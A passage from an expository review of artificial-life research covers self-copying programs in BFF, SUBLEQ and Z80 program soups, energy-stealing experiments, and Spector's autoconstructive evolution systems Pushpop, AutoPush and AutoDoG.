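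| `,` | Copy the byte at the write head to the read head |
| `[` | If the byte at the read head is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the byte at the read head is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

The value zero matters only because the brackets test for it, and the other 245 values do nothing when run.

One replicator from these experiments begins with the eight instructions `[ [ { . > ] - ]` and ends with the same eight in reverse order. The bytes in between do nothing. If it is the first program on the tape, it copies itself as follows:

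1. Both heads start at byte 1. This byte is not zero, so the two opening brackets have no effect.
2. The `{` moves the write head left. The tape's ends are connected, so the head lands on byte 128.
3. The `.` copies byte 1 to byte 128.
4. The `>` moves the read head to byte 2.
5. The first `]` finds that byte 2 is not zero and sends execution back to the `{`. The next pass copies byte 2 to byte 127, and so on.

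After 64 passes, the second half of the tape is a mirror image of the first. This program reads the same in both directions, so its mirror image is an exact copy. Each pass takes four steps, and the whole copy takes fewer than 260. The loop then copies the second half back over the first, which changes nothing.

The remaining `-` and `]` protect the program against zeros. If the read head reaches a zero, the inner loop ends. The `-` then changes the zero to 255, and the second `]` restarts the copying.

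The designers supplied an instruction that copies a byte, and they gave every program a fixed length and a turn to run. Unlike an Avida program, a BFF program therefore never has to allocate memory or divide. But the designers supplied no ancestor program or fitness score, and nobody chooses which programs to copy. The number of programs never changes, so a replicator can spread only by overwriting others.

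### When replicators took over

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could not detect individual replicators reliably, so they looked for signs that replicators had taken over the soup. A soup full of copies compresses far better than a random one. They compared the soup's compressed size with the size predicted from the frequencies of single bytes, so that a soup in which some bytes had merely become more common would not count as a takeover.

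They ran 1,000 soups under each of several conditions:

| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with background mutation | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Random, with background mutation | 128 epochs | 0.3% (3 runs) |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

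Takeovers were also about as common when the researchers turned off mutation but kept the random pairings. Higher mutation rates generally made takeovers happen sooner. The replicators were short enough that even the highest rates tested were far below the error threshold.

Half the time, a lone replicator is the second program on the tape, and its partner's code may destroy it before it can run. This helps explain why the hand-written replicator took over only 22 percent of the time. Once a replicator has many copies, it spreads quickly, since about 17 doublings fill the soup. On a grid where programs meet only their neighbours, spreading takes longer, and several kinds of replicator can coexist and compete.

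The researchers also traced one run by giving every byte a label that stayed with it when a program copied it. The first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355, after an interaction moved bytes from one program to another. It could not handle zeros. Zeros then spread through the soup, and later a new family of replicators took over.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Their evidence shows that mutation is unnecessary and suggests that few replicators were present at the start. If takeovers happened at a constant rate and had occurred in 40 percent of runs by 16,000 epochs, about 4 runs in 1,000 would have a takeover within the first 128 epochs, close to the 3 the researchers observed.

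But the evidence does not show that interaction finds replicators efficiently. A soup goes through about 2 billion programs in 16,000 epochs, counting each program again after every run. Two billion random programs might also contain many replicators, and the compression test could not show how many.

### The failure with SUBLEQ

The group also tried other languages. Replicators took over in Z80 machine code, which *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) later combined with tasks. They also took over in a version of Forth, in almost every run and within 1,000 epochs. Replication was easy in Forth because a single byte could copy itself into the neighbouring program, and longer replicators built on this.

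The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The instruction reads three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It subtracts the value at address *b* from the value at address *a* and jumps to address *c* if the result is zero or less. Otherwise it continues with the next three numbers. Repeating this operation is enough to carry out any computation.

The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes. They then designed a variant, RSUBLEQ4, in which addresses are relative to the current position, and wrote a 25-byte replicator in it. In both languages, a hand-written replicator often took over the soup quickly. Without one, the soups remained almost completely random even after billions of runs.

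Random code did not produce SUBLEQ replicators, although working ones exist. Cotler and colleagues' proof that a system can support any computation without supporting self-copying therefore does not explain the failure. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the replicator's length. If all 25 bytes had to be exact, only about one in 10⁶⁰ random sequences of that length would work.

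Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. The BFF replicator traced above has 16 active bytes, and any one exact 16-byte sequence would also be far too rare to find by chance. As in Avida, the odds depend on how many different sequences can copy themselves. The SUBLEQ soups also lacked any process that made some bytes or pieces of code more common than others, whereas BFF soups usually changed measurably in the first 1,000 epochs. The length explanation would be easier to judge if the researchers had tested a range of languages that differed only in the length of their shortest replicators.

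### Detecting the first replicator

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF: Simple explanations for complex phenomena*, re-examined the role of luck using a method for recognising individual replicators. Versari and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both papers. The group credits Vassilis Papadopoulos with pointing out that random search finds replicators quickly.

Their detector puts a program in the first half of a tape, fills the second half with random bytes and runs it. It then moves whatever is in the second half to the first, fills the second half with new random bytes and runs the tape again. A chain of five runs tests whether the program's offspring can reproduce too. The detector repeats the chain nine times with different random bytes, because a replicator should work whatever the other half of the tape contains.

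The detector then compares the nine final tapes. In the first halves, it counts the positions where at least three tapes have the same byte as the original program. In the second halves, it counts the positions where at least three tapes agree with one another. The lower of the two counts is the program's score, from 0 to 64, and a program that scores 48 or more is classed as a replicator. The cutoff is below 64 because some bytes have no function and need not be copied. Nine random tapes would usually score zero, and Knierim and colleagues found that any cutoff above about 20 gave similar results.

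The number of runs in a chain is odd because some replicators produce a mirror image that differs from the original, and the mirror image then produces the original. After an odd number of runs, the program in the first half is the original again.

The detector can give false positives. One program scored 56 although it shifted itself by two bytes with each copy and would eventually have destroyed its copying code. The detector also misses programs that copy themselves to the wrong position, which could matter if imperfect copiers are a step towards complete ones. In one of the first BFF runs, which Agüera y Arcas described in Nautilus, imperfect replicators appeared almost immediately, but copying of whole programs began only after about 6 million interactions.

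### Interaction against random sampling

In 100 BFF runs, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so the detector had tested an average of 5 million programs by then. Knierim and colleagues then drew programs at random, without interaction, and needed an average of 29 million to find a replicator, about six times as many.

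Random programs were much more likely to copy themselves when the researchers changed the frequencies of the bytes, as Adami and LaBar had done in Avida. Only a few of the 256 byte values are instructions, so a uniformly random program consists mostly of bytes that do nothing. The researchers tried three other distributions. The first used the frequencies with which BFF programs wrote each byte shortly before a takeover. The second made each byte an instruction half the time. The third did the same but included the value 64 among the instructions, because it can help set the two heads exactly one program length apart, so that a program copies itself to the right place.

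These results give the expected number of replicators in a random soup of 131,072 programs, which is the size of the soup divided by the average number of programs needed to find one:

| Byte frequencies | Programs per replicator | Expected replicators in the soup | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bytes equally common | 29 million | 0.0045 | 0.5% |
| As written by BFF programs | 1.7 million | 0.08 | 7% |
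| Half instructions | 450,000 | 0.29 | 25% |
| Half instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 | 1.4 | 75% |

Only about one soup in 220 would contain a replicator at the start if its bytes were drawn uniformly, but most would if the bytes were drawn from the best distribution. Sampling from that distribution found a replicator about 53 times as fast as running BFF, measured by the number of programs. Knierim and colleagues give a factor of roughly 25, which is consistent with counting interactions instead of programs.

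Even one replicator in 29 million random programs is a surprisingly high rate when each program is 64 bytes long. In Adami and LaBar's terms, this rate means that a replicator needs only 3.1 bytes of information. The BFF variant in these experiments allows a copying program of four bytes. A specific four-byte sequence that could start at any of 61 positions would appear in about one in 70 million programs, so a few alternative versions would be enough to explain the observed rate.

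The exact figures from Knierim and colleagues should not be applied to the 2024 experiments, because the two papers used different variants of BFF. The newer variant has a single copying instruction that also moves the read head, which makes replicators shorter. In a soup of 131,072 programs, 2.5 million interactions take only about 38 epochs, but most soups in the older variant had not been taken over after 16,000 epochs. Unless nearly all replicators in the older variant died out undetected, they must have been much harder to find there. Knierim and colleagues do report very similar results in several variants, and their figures are compatible with the takeovers seen in 2024. If one soup in 220 starts with a replicator and 22 percent of replicators take over, about one run in 1,000 should have a takeover from the start, and 3 in 1,000 were observed.

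### Is the comparison fair?

Drawing a whole new program changes far more bytes than an interaction does. In the newer variant of BFF, an interaction changed about 1 percent of the bytes at first and about 2 percent shortly before a takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tested a slower search, in which every byte of every program had a small chance of changing and programs never interacted.

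These are the average numbers of programs the slower search tested before it found a replicator:

| Byte frequencies | 1% of bytes change | 2% of bytes change |
|---|---|---|
| All bytes equally common | 440 million | 200 million |
| As written by BFF programs | 19 million | 10 million |
| Half instructions | 4.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Half instructions or the value 64 | 990,000 | 520,000 |

BFF needed 5 million, so the result depends on the byte frequencies. Interaction was at least 40 times as fast as mutation with uniform bytes, and two to four times as fast as mutation with the frequencies BFF produced. It was slower only than mutation with the two distributions people designed.

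Knierim and colleagues conclude that BFF is no better at finding replicators than a simple random process. This is true when the random process uses well-chosen byte frequencies. Simply making half the bytes instructions was enough to beat BFF, and some chemical environments might likewise be rich in useful building blocks. But the value 64 works because the designers knew how long the programs were, whereas interaction started from uniformly distributed bytes, without such tuning. Interaction is a better search than blind mutation, but not an unusually powerful one, and part of its advantage seems to come from making useful bytes more common.

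### What copied pieces contribute

Interaction could also help by joining useful pieces of code into larger ones, an effect that byte frequencies do not capture. Greenbaum and Pargellis described this process in Amoeba, and Knierim and colleagues tested a claim that BFF replicators cannot emerge without it.

They defined a merger as the copying of two or more adjacent bytes that no program had copied together before. Mergers can build on one another. If a program copies A and B together, and another later copies AB together with C, the second merger is deeper than the first, and the resulting string has more sources. The researchers limited the depth of mergers or the number of sources. They cancelled any interaction that exceeded the limit and restored both programs.

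Replicators still appeared under these limits, and only the tightest limits noticeably delayed them. The strictest setting prohibited copying, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Even then, 40 percent of runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs. BFF can therefore produce replicators without assembling them from copied pieces, although the interaction at epoch 2,354 in the traced run suggests that it may sometimes assemble them that way.

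The limits prevented takeovers, probably because a replicator's first copy of itself can count as a merger. If the replicator's bytes come from many sources, copying them together exceeds the limit, and the system cancels the interaction that would have produced offspring. An experimenter who looked only for takeovers would wrongly conclude that no replicator had appeared.

Both papers are therefore compatible with the view that random sampling can find a replicator, but that the replicator cannot spread unless it can run and overwrite other programs. The 2024 paper treated the rise of replicators as evidence that self-modification creates them, but the 2026 paper shows that chance is a serious alternative explanation and that takeovers are a poor measure of when replicators first appear.

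### Why this is not yet a model of recombination

BFF programs constantly exchange code in a way that resembles recombination, but Knierim and colleagues do not think this is a good model of either crossover between parents' genomes or horizontal transfer. They believe both forms of recombination are powerful in biology, and they consider finding a good model of either an open problem.

In biology, recombination helps most when it combines mutations that selection already favours. Before the first replicator appears in BFF, no program spreads by copying itself better than others, so exchanges between programs mostly mix code that selection has not acted on. A copied piece also often ends up where it has no function. Avida's built-in crossover avoids both problems because it swaps matching code between working programs.

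The search for a first replicator is thus a poor test of whether recombination is useful. As with Tierra, a better test would compare soups with and without exchange of code, starting after a takeover, when the soup is full of varied, working replicators. Neither BFF paper reports such a comparison.

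## Self-copying programs that must also solve tasks or share energy

In BFF, a program that could copy itself didn't need to do anything else. Two soups from 2026 add further demands. In one, programs that calculate a polynomial correctly interact more often. In the other, running code uses up energy, and programs can take energy from each other. Both start with random code for the Z80, a processor that many home computers used around 1980.

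### Correct answers and chances to interact

In July 2026, several of the researchers who built BFF published a soup in which programs are given polynomials to calculate. It has 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each on a grid, divided into 32 groups of 16,384. Each group has its own polynomial. Eighteen of the polynomials are linear, such as *n* + 1, ten are quadratic and four are cubic.

In each epoch, every program has a 1 in 64 chance that a random byte replaces one of its own. The system then pairs up neighbouring programs and treats each pair as follows:

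1. It runs one of the two programs by itself on three different inputs between 0 and 15.
2. If all three answers are correct, the pair interacts with a probability of up to 1. Otherwise the probability is 0.3.
3. If the pair interacts, the system runs both programs on a shared tape of 64 bytes for at most 512 steps, as in BFF.

A correct answer lets a program interact more often, but the program must still be able to copy itself to leave offspring. A program that copies itself but gives wrong answers can still spread, though it has fewer opportunities. Avida similarly rewards programs with processor time.

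Slow programs lose part of their reward. At the usual setting, a program that finds the right answer and halts after 55 steps interacts with probability 0.97. One that never halts uses all 512 steps and interacts with probability 0.70.

### Copiers that leave room for other code

The first replicators to spread consist of two alternating instructions. One loads the next two bytes of the program into a register, a small store inside the processor. The other pushes the register's contents onto the stack. The stack is an area of memory that starts at the end of the 64 bytes and grows backwards, so the pushed bytes land in the partner. If the two loaded bytes are the codes for "push" and "load", the program fills its partner with copies of its own code.

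*Life in Z80*, by Mordvintsev, Niklasson and colleagues, traces how such a replicator arose among random 16-byte programs. Some programs contained a "call" instruction, which pushes the address of the next instruction onto the stack before jumping elsewhere. These programs covered the memory with addresses, which the processor later ran as if they were code. Most of these addresses had little effect, but one call pushed the address 4,565, whose two bytes are also the codes for "push" and "load". (An address can be larger than the memory because it wraps around.) The call repeated until it overwrote itself. The processor then ran the bytes the call had written, and those bytes copied themselves.

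Each push copies only two bytes, so these replicators fill the whole program with copying code and leave no room for a task. Later replicators use LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The shortest version the researchers tested needs four bytes, two to set the destination to the start of the partner and two for the LDIR instruction, which leaves 28 bytes free for other code. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already seen block copiers replace stack-based ones in a Z80 soup without tasks.

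Mutations are also less likely to hit short copying code. If any change to the copying code is fatal and changes elsewhere are harmless, a replicator with four essential bytes out of 32 has an 88 percent chance of surviving one random change and a 34 percent chance of surviving eight. With 11 essential bytes, the chances are 66 and 3 percent. The researchers tested this with 100 trials for each type of replicator, in which they repeatedly mutated a program and let it copy itself. The compact replicators were more robust than those that push bytes onto the stack, and the differences were statistically significant after one, four and eight mutations.

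Tasks made the compact replicators take over sooner in a comparison of 100 runs with tasks and 100 without. Block copying spread more slowly without tasks, even though every chosen pair interacted in those runs, which gave programs more opportunities to copy themselves. Competition for space within each program is a good explanation, because a program that consists entirely of copying code has no room for code that solves tasks, so it can never earn the higher probability of interacting.

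The researchers also disabled LDIR and two related instructions. That left LDD, which copies one byte at a time and needs a loop around it. In the version they tested, LDD and its loop took 11 bytes. Compact replicators still evolved, but so slowly that the researchers extended the runs from 1 million epochs to 10 million.

The programs evolved to use LDIR, a copying instruction that the Z80's designers had supplied. Cotler and colleagues note that programs in program soups generally copy their description, while the system's fixed rules provide the machinery that executes it. An LDIR replicator depends on these rules even more than a BFF program does, because one instruction copies the whole genome.

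### Bytes with two functions

Some programs saved space and time by using the same bytes for copying and for their task. Z80 instructions vary in length, so the meaning of a byte depends on where the processor starts reading. One program that calculates *n*² contains a four-byte instruction that loads a number from memory. The instruction's last two bytes are also the code for LDIR.

During a test, the program usually runs the long instruction and copies nothing. It then checks the register that holds the input. If the register is zero, the program jumps back into the middle of the long instruction, the processor reads the last two bytes as LDIR, and the program copies itself. The register is always zero during an interaction, and it is also zero in one test out of 16, when the input is zero.

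Skipping the copy during a test saves 32 to 46 steps, which raises the probability of interaction by only 2 or 3 percentage points, whereas halting promptly can raise it by almost 30. This may be why halting became common while behaviour that differed between tests and interactions remained rare. In 800 runs with different penalties for slowness, programs facing higher penalties ran for fewer steps and were somewhat more likely to halt only during tests.

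In a larger soup with 64 groups, one 32-byte program evolved to calculate *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n* and still copy itself. Its first byte, which has the value 32, is both part of a jump instruction and the address to which the program copies itself. Changing one other byte made the program calculate a polynomial of degree 14.

### Sparse mixing between groups

Programs usually interact with their neighbours, but in the standard setup each interaction has a 5 percent chance of using a partner from anywhere on the grid, which lets solutions spread between groups. Without this mixing, no group solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. Populations with 50 percent mixing also solved significantly fewer tasks than those with 5 percent, probably because programs suited to other tasks kept overwriting local ones.

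The benefit came from having different tasks in connected groups. When the researchers gave the whole grid a single polynomial, 32 times as many programs worked on that task as before. But in separate runs for each of the 32 polynomials, these populations solved at most 15, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help significantly.

The researchers also recorded which groups had supplied programs to each group before it solved its task. They found a common route from 2*n* through *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n* to the cubic polynomials. When they gave the whole population these tasks in order, it did much better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than a population that started with *n*, *n*² and *n*³, the order that looks simplest to a person.

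In this soup, moving whole programs between groups can help even without recombination, because the groups have different tasks and a program may bring an ability that its new group lacks. The benefit of mixing is therefore not evidence that recombination helped. In the yeast populations described earlier, by contrast, mixing without recombination did not help.

### Evolved copying against built-in copying

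To find out what evolved copying contributes, the researchers built a version in which the system does the copying. When two programs interact in this version, the first simply replaces the second with an exact copy of itself. Each version ran 2,000 times for a million epochs:

| Polynomials | Solved with evolved copying | Solved with built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | In a large majority of runs | In a large majority of runs |
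| 10 quadratic | In about 50–60% of runs | In over 96% of runs on average |
| 4 cubic | In 4–7% of runs | In 21–31% of runs |

Built-in copying leaves all 32 bytes for the task. One program that calculates *n* + 1 needed three bytes, while one that also had to copy itself used nine. Built-in copying also makes no errors and prevents programs from exchanging pieces of code. Any of these differences could have affected the results. A version with built-in copying and only 28 usable bytes would help separate their effects.

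Populations with built-in copying got new code only from mutation, and they solved more of the hard tasks. This is consistent with a suggestion by Knierim and colleagues that well-tuned mutation may be as good as interaction between programs at evolving code for a particular purpose.

Evolved copying produced more varied histories than built-in copying. With built-in copying, the programs that solved a given task came from the same group in most runs, whereas with evolved copying they came from several different groups. The difference remained at every mutation rate the researchers tried, so it was not simply due to more errors. However, their method identifies the last successful group from which a lineage received material, and the useful code may have arisen in a different group. The greater variety gave no advantage in solving these tasks.

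Avida provides earlier evidence that good copying can get in the way of other abilities. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015) studied 75 random programs of 15 instructions that could reproduce. Like the shorter Avida replicators, they fell into two main types, plus one hybrid. The more common type, with 62 programs, included those that evolved the fastest copying. But 36 of these 62 evolved no logic operations in any of ten populations when the researchers rewarded them, compared with two of the 12 of the other type.

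The order of selection also mattered. LaBar and colleagues let all the programs evolve faster copying for 1,000 generations before rewarding logic operations. Only seven of the 62 then evolved an operation in at least one population, down from 26. The other type did about as well as before.

Faster copying uses up space in a program. In the common type, a program whose copying loop has four instructions, one of which copies, takes a calculated 71 steps to reproduce. Adding a second copying instruction reduces this to about 48, but it occupies one of only 15 positions, and a mutation that replaces it slows the program down again. In the Z80 soup, however, LDIR was a better and shorter way to copy, so selection for copying and for tasks favoured the same change.

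Most of the dominant replicators that the researchers inspected in the polynomial soup reproduced asexually, but programs could still mix by accident. For example, the program for *n* + 1 copies only its nine working bytes, so its offspring keeps the other 23 bytes of the program it replaces. Those 23 bytes never run because the program halts before reaching them. The researchers did not study recombination systematically and left open whether programs could evolve to exchange code in both directions.

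### What stealing costs

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) used energy to limit copying in a Z80 soup. Each of the 16,384 programs can store up to 255 units of energy and usually receives 24 before an interaction. The two programs in a pair run at the same time on the shared 64 bytes. At each step, a program's chance of running its next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with three-quarters of the energy gets about three-quarters of the steps. Each step uses one unit, and execution stops when the pair runs out, even in the middle of a copy.

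The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which lets a program take energy from its partner. The program usually receives 80 percent of what its partner loses, and the rest disappears.

For example, suppose that two programs start with 24 units each, that a copy takes 11 steps, and that a thief takes one unit from its partner at each step. If both programs complete their steps, this is the energy each has left:

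| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | 2 |
| Program steals | 21.8 | 10.8 |

When a thief meets a program that does not steal, both spend 11 of their 24 units on copying. The thief then takes 11 units from its partner but receives only 8.8, so it ends with 21.8 units and its partner with 2. Stealing leaves a program with more energy whatever its partner does, but two thieves end up with less than two programs that do not steal. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models where individuals meet at random and reproduce according to their payoffs, thieves take over.

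Larger thefts can prevent the thief from reproducing. If a thief takes δ units per step, the pair loses 1 + 0.2δ units each time, including the energy used to run the step. A pair with 48 units runs out before completing the eleventh step if 11(1 + 0.2δ) is greater than 48, or when δ is above about 16.8. Consistent with this limit, thieves in simulations without mutation did much worse when they took 32 units at a time than when they took 16. But a pair that has saved enough energy from earlier interactions can survive larger thefts.

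### How a copier defeated a thief

Jha and colleagues recorded one encounter step by step. A program that copied itself without stealing had 200 units of energy, and a thief had 157:

1. The thief stole 16 units. After losses and the cost of the step, it gained 11.
2. The copier overwrote the thief's first STEAL instruction, but the thief had a second one and used it. The thief now had 179 units and the copier had 165.
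3. The thief's loop returned to its beginning, where the copier had written new bytes. These sent the thief's processor to a "halt" instruction in the copier's half of the memory.
4. The copier wrote itself over the thief, one byte at a time.

The copier had 127 units left, but its new copy had 177. Energy stays with the place in memory when the program there changes, so the copy got the energy the thief had collected. This is one selected example, and the copier started with more energy, but it shows how a program can lose by stealing when its partner can overwrite it.

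### Evidence that stealing declines

Stealing generally stayed limited in the main experiments but did not disappear. In a test without mutation, Jha and colleagues added thieves to a random soup as 1 percent of the population. Thieves never exceeded 20 percent of the population, whether programs interacted at random or only with their neighbours.

The researchers also tested whether stealing was rare only because it wasted energy. They shortened STEAL to a single byte, which made it easier to evolve, and ran ten populations for each of 24 combinations of efficiency and amount stolen. Raising efficiency from 25 to 95 percent had no clear effect on its own, although it should have made stealing much more common if waste were the whole explanation. The amount a thief received correlated only weakly with the proportion of thieves (0.14).

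In another version, stealing spread widely. Programs received no new energy while they had more than 128 units, and the program with more energy in each pair always ran first. Stealing from a program above the limit could bring it below, making it eligible for new energy. Stealing could therefore increase the total energy supply, and selection for energy favoured it in some conditions. Whether stealing defeats itself depends on how the designers supply energy.

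Jha and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified model that replaces the changing amount of energy with an average. The proof covers only thefts large enough to starve the pair, and the evidence for smaller thefts comes from simulations.

### Copying before or after the contest

A simpler simulation suggests why thieves can fail even when stealing gains them energy immediately. Its 1,000 agents meet in random pairs, and each agent either always cooperates or always steals. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two thieves lose half a unit each. When a thief meets a cooperator, the thief gains 3.5 units and the cooperator loses 2. One agent then overwrites the other, and each agent's chance of overwriting its partner equals its share of the pair's total energy.

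Suppose a thief and a cooperator start with 10 units each. If their chances of winning depend on their energy after the theft, the thief has 13.5 units to the cooperator's 8 and wins 63 percent of the time. Thieves take over under this rule, even though mutual theft destroys energy.

If the two agents' energy before the theft determines the winner, each has an even chance. The winner's strategy then occupies both places and has the energy in both, so half of the time the stolen energy goes to a cooperator, and cooperation takes over. Cooperation also takes over if copying comes before the interaction, because the two agents then have the same strategy when they receive their payoffs, and two cooperators gain energy while two thieves lose it.

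The researchers next let agents inherit a timing rule along with their strategy. Cooperators took over when mutual theft reduced total energy or left it unchanged. When mutual theft increased total energy, cooperators still kept a substantial share of the population.

The simulation supports the researchers' explanation that stealing declined because it wasted energy and because programs could evolve how they copied themselves. But people designed its three timing rules, whereas Z80 programs copy and steal in the same stretch of execution. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had classified evolved Z80 programs by timing and shown that a program's timing type predicted how much it stole.

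### Neighbours, unequal energy and joint tasks

When every program received the same energy, stealing stayed rare even if programs could meet others beyond their neighbours. Letting them meet only neighbours led to more complex replicators and made the programs in a soup more alike, since copies of the same replicator could form clusters.

Limiting programs to meeting their neighbours made much more difference when some parts of the grid received more energy than others. Populations stayed simple and low on energy when programs met at random, but when they met only neighbours, efficient replicators appeared first in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. A program in a rich area could rely on a steady energy supply while its copying code improved, which was impossible when partners came from anywhere on the grid.

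In experiments without stealing, populations whose programs copied themselves more often had less energy at the end. Selection for rapid copying can therefore leave a population with less energy for anything else.

Jha and colleagues also gave programs arithmetic tasks that brought extra energy. Programs solved more of these tasks when free energy was scarce. In one version, a program could either work alone, by adding a constant to its own input, or do a joint task, by adding its partner's input to its own. Each program received 6 units of reward if both did the joint task and 5 if both worked alone. If only one did the joint task, it received 2 and its partner received 7. A program therefore received more by working alone, whatever its partner did, but the populations mostly evolved to solve the joint task, and more so when programs interacted only with neighbours. Success at the joint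 task fell sharply when programs had to evolve their own way of sharing inputs.

### Is this cooperation?

In the main experiments, Jha and colleagues call a program a cooperator if it copies itself without stealing. Such a program still destroys its partner by overwriting it, and it cannot give its partner energy because these experiments had no instruction for doing so. Biologists usually use "cooperation" for behaviour that helps others survive or reproduce. By that standard, most of these programs only avoid a wasteful form of competition.

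The term fits better once copies of one replicator fill a neighbourhood. Overwriting an identical program destroys no genetic information, and relatives can use the energy that a program leaves intact. Animals that help close kin can spread their genes in a similar way.

It can also be hard to tell which program benefits. In a version without stealing, each operation used energy from the program whose memory was in use, even if its partner was running the code. Some programs evolved to run copying code in their partner's half, which used the partner's energy. Jha and colleagues describe these strategies as both mutualistic and exploitative. The strategies persisted almost only where programs kept meeting the same neighbours.

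If a pair runs out of energy during a copy, the overwriting may be incomplete, leaving one half of the memory with code from both programs. Jha and colleagues' formal model treats such mixtures as failed copies, but some might work in practice. The researchers leave open whether this accidental crossover helps populations adapt when their environment changes. The control with built-in copying in the polynomial soup prevented such mixtures, but it also gave programs more space and perfect copying, so its results cannot show whether crossover helps.

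## Programs and neural networks that produce their own offspring

Programs in the Z80 soup evolved their own copying code, but random mutations and accidents caused the variation among their offspring. Since 2001, the computer scientist Lee Spector and colleagues have built several systems in which programs also control how their offspring differ from them, an approach they call autoconstructive evolution.

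Autoconstructive evolution is a form of genetic programming, in which a computer generates random programs, tests them on a problem and makes each new generation by altering and combining the better ones. People normally write the procedures for mutation and recombination, which is usually called crossover in this field. In autoconstructive evolution, each program contains the code that builds its children. The children inherit this code, often with changes, so the methods of mutation and recombination can evolve along with the solutions.

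People still choose the problem, and software they wrote picks the parents based on their results. This is therefore a breeder setting, but the breeder decides only which programs reproduce, not how they do it.

### A language for mixed-up programs

Spector designed a language called Push for this purpose. It keeps each type of data on its own stack. Instructions take items from the tops of the stacks and put their results back on top. The program `2 3 integer_mult 4.1 5.2 float_add` leaves 6 on the stack for whole numbers and 9.3 on the stack for decimals. An instruction does nothing if there is too little data for it. *Genetic Programming with Autoconstructive Evolution* (Spector, 2017) shows that a similar program gives the same results after its parts are interleaved and two useless instructions are added. Like Tierra's machine language, Push therefore tolerates changes that would crash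 most programs.

Code is also a type of data in Push, so a program can leave an answer to its problem on one stack and a child on another.

### One generation, step by step

The best-documented system is AutoDoG, which Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, introduced. It produces a new generation as follows:

1. It runs every program on a set of test cases and records the errors.
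2. It selects two parents. For each one, it shuffles the test cases, keeps only the programs that did best on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the second case, and so on. A program that is excellent on a few cases and poor on the rest can therefore become a parent.
3. It runs one of the parents again, this time to build a child. Instructions that read the problem's inputs now do nothing, and the genomes of both parents are available on a stack. The program can copy, delete, duplicate or randomise their genes, each of which holds one instruction or constant.
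4. It tests the child by running it several times with itself as its mate. The resulting temporary children must differ from the child and from one another, and some must differ from it by different amounts.
5. If the child passes, it joins the next generation. If it fails, AutoDoG tries a new random program in its place, and if that fails too, it adds a program with an empty genome.

A program can use its mate's code by fetching the second genome with one instruction and copying a stretch of it into the first with another. A program that does not use the second genome reproduces asexually. Recombination is optional and under the program's control, as Ray had wanted for Tierra. It can also change gradually, unlike the swap in Avida, which was built into the software.

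### Why the designers ban clones

Without the test in step 4, a program could fetch its own genome and return it unchanged. If such a program did fairly well on the problem, its identical descendants would soon fill the population, and evolution would end because they could only produce more copies of themselves. Selection also favours accurate copying in living things, but it becomes too weak to remove the last errors, whereas a Push program can copy itself perfectly with a single instruction.

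Mutating the clones from outside would restart evolution, but there would then be little selection pressure for programs to evolve mutation methods of their own. This seems to be the case in Avida, where organisms generally copy themselves exactly and the software adds the errors. Spector and colleagues note that Avida's organisms could contain code for varying their offspring, but that researchers have rarely seen such code and have never seen it contribute much to evolution.

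The ban on clones does not guarantee useful variation. A program can pass the test by making small random changes, and its descendants may all keep making the same kind of change. The programs would then continue to evolve while their methods of variation stayed the same.

### Pushpop and AutoPush

People had evolved self-copying programs in genetic programming before. Cotler and colleagues recount that John Koza, a pioneer of the field, found some by random search among Lisp programs and then evolved them further. But Spector (2010) writes in *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* that Koza's programs had very limited tools for solving problems and building offspring.

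Spector's first system, Pushpop, started from random programs and let them produce a potential child for every test case. Programs could hold contests among the rest of the population to choose a mate. They could use the mate's code to build children and to calculate their own answers, which made it hard to understand how a solution worked. Pushpop solved only simple problems, such as finding the formula *y* = 5*x*² + *x* − 2 from examples.

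Its main result was that populations that adapted well contained more distinct types of program, and that their mothers and children differed by a relatively large and fairly consistent amount. Spector ran Pushpop both with and without instructions for sexual reproduction, but drew no conclusions about the value of sex.

The next system, AutoPush, was asexual by design. It also restricted which programs could reproduce, for example by favouring lineages whose performance had recently changed. It found formulas such as *y* = *x*³ − 2*x*² − *x*, and Spector traced the ancestry of that solution. An early ancestor built children by adding one random instruction to the front of its code. Six generations later, a descendant had two main parts and added a random instruction to the front of each. The solution appeared in the next generation and inherited this method. The trace shows that a way of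 mutating can itself mutate, but a single lineage isn't enough to establish that the new way was better.

### Harder problems and unstable populations

AutoDoG was the first of these systems to solve a problem that was also hard for ordinary genetic programming. A program had to print a given text with each space replaced by a line break, and count the characters that were not spaces or line breaks. AutoDoG succeeded in about 5 to 10 percent of runs, compared with about 50 percent for the best earlier methods with human-written operators.

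Spector and colleagues compared a successful ordinary run with a successful AutoDoG run. They measured how much each child differed from its parent by counting the edits needed to turn one genome into the other. In the ordinary run, the distance stayed below about 200 once the random starting population had settled. In the AutoDoG run, half the distances were below 20, but some were close to 2,500. The distances formed clusters, which suggests that several methods of reproduction coexisted.

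Some of these methods failed badly. In one group of programs, genomes shrank from about 100 genes in generation 25 to almost none by generation 75. In another, genomes grew in steps until they reached the maximum of 800 genes and stayed there for about 50 generations. Human-written operators in the ordinary run kept genome lengths within a narrow range.

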